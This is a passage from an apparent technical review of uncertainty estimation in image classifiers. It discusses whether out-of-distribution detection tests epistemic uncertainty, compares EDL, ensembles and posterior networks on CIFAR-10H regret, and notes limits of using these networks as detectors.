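Bootstrap distillation requires training 101 networks, although prediction still takes one pass. Training a five-member ensemble takes far less computation, so bootstrap distillation makes sense mainly when prediction has to be fast.

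### Whether OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jakub Paplhám and colleagues question whether OOD detection is a suitable test of epistemic uncertainty. The critics discussed so far accept the test but doubt what the networks measure. Paplhám and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the avoidable part of the expected loss, whereas the ideal OOD score is a ratio of densities. More training data reduces a classifier's regret but leaves that ratio unchanged, so measuring epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs require different scores.

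Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained 14 methods with three random seeds each and ranked them by how well their epistemic scores identified the images with high regret. The correlation between this ranking and the one for OOD detection was only 0.18 on near OOD data and 0.04 on far. The regret ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between seeds.

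With only 14 methods, a measured correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.65, which rules out close agreement but not a moderate relationship. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces with age estimates, at 0.64 for near and 0.47 for far OOD data. OOD detection therefore seems to be an unreliable test of epistemic uncertainty, though it may still be relevant.

The next table shows how well several methods identified regret on CIFAR-10H under log loss. A score of 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's two estimates.

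| Method | Regret, epistemic score | Regret, aleatoric score | Correlation of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.999 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.772 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.805 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.892 |
| Posterior Network | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.980 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 1.858 | 0.526 | −0.625 |

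EDL was the best of the 14 methods by a wide margin, which is surprising given how much its epistemic uncertainty has been criticized. But its aleatoric estimate did just as well, so the result doesn't show that EDL can separate a lack of knowledge from noise in the data.

EDL's low confidence may explain its lead. For an image that clearly belongs to one class, the regret under log loss is −ln of the probability given to that class. With ten classes, the regret is 0.60 nats if EDL has 10 units of evidence for the right class and 0.09 if it has 100. In such cases, low evidence causes the regret, and vacuity is by definition high when evidence is low. Mucsányi and colleagues found that EDL's predictions on CIFAR-10 were accurate but very uncertain, so low evidence could account for much of its regret.

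If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink under a loss that counts only wrong answers, because a cautious correct prediction has no regret under that loss. Paplhám and colleagues do find that the regret ranking depends heavily on the loss. The correlations between rankings under different losses are only 0.25 to 0.44.

EDL's lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-10H also disappeared on most other datasets. The Pareto gap measures how far a method's two estimates fall short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, errors and regret. On CIFAR-10H, EDL's gap was 0.06 and the ensemble's was 0.26. On eight other image datasets, where the networks learned from the full distribution of human labels, EDL's gap was smaller than the ensemble's on two, larger on five and the same on one.

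The Natural Posterior Network's score of 1.858 is far worse than random. The network apparently assigned more evidence to images on which its predictions were worse. Shen and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they re-tested OOD detection with mutual information as the score. A single bad training run is a less likely explanation because the failure appeared in two separate studies.

Paplhám and colleagues disagree with Mucsányi and colleagues about what a high correlation between the two estimates means. True aleatoric uncertainty and regret can also be correlated, for example when a classifier makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images. The correlation between these true values was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, so a high correlation between the estimates is not necessarily a failure. But EDL's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, which allows them to differ on almost no images, while a correlation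 of 0.87 still allows differences on many.

### Whether a useful detector has to be a faithful measure

One can accept the theorem and still use Dirichlet networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the networks' critics partly agree. Shen and colleagues write that practitioners can still use these methods as efficient out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, and Jürgens and colleagues note that detection needs only relative uncertainty.

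The reply is logically sound for detection, because a user doesn't need to know what vacuity represents to set the threshold at the value that 95% of familiar validation images stay below.

The re-test by Shen and colleagues gives this reply some support. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Belief Matching, whose uncertainty has a fixed target, detected images of house numbers as well as bootstrap distillation did. Bootstrap distillation did better on the harder test of telling CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet. Its more faithful measure of uncertainty may have helped, but it also had the most accurate classifier, which could explain the gap.

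Even a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty isn't always the most useful guide in active learning, where a user chooses which images to have labelled next. Paplhám and colleagues tried choosing the images with the highest true regret, which a perfect measure would identify. On most of their image datasets, this worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Choosing by the ordinary entropy of the predictions generally worked better. An image with high regret may be so unusual that the network learns little about other images from its label.

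The reply fails when a decision depends on the size of the uncertainty. A hospital might collect more scans until a network's average vacuity falls below 0.1. With ten classes and a λ of 0.1, the ideal vacuity stays at 0.5 however many scans the hospital collects, so the network would never reach that threshold. With a λ of 0.0001, it could reach the threshold with far too little data. The reply also fails if the hospital wants to send ambiguous scans to a second doctor and unfamiliar ones to the engineers, because EDL's two estimates rank images almost identically.

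The theorem does not cover outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so it gives no general reason to expect these networks to succeed even when they are used only for detection. Good results on one OOD dataset are therefore limited evidence of good results on another. EDL separated scrambled images from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100. Ensembles offer no guarantee either, so users of both methods have to test them on the kinds of unfamiliar input they are likely to meet.
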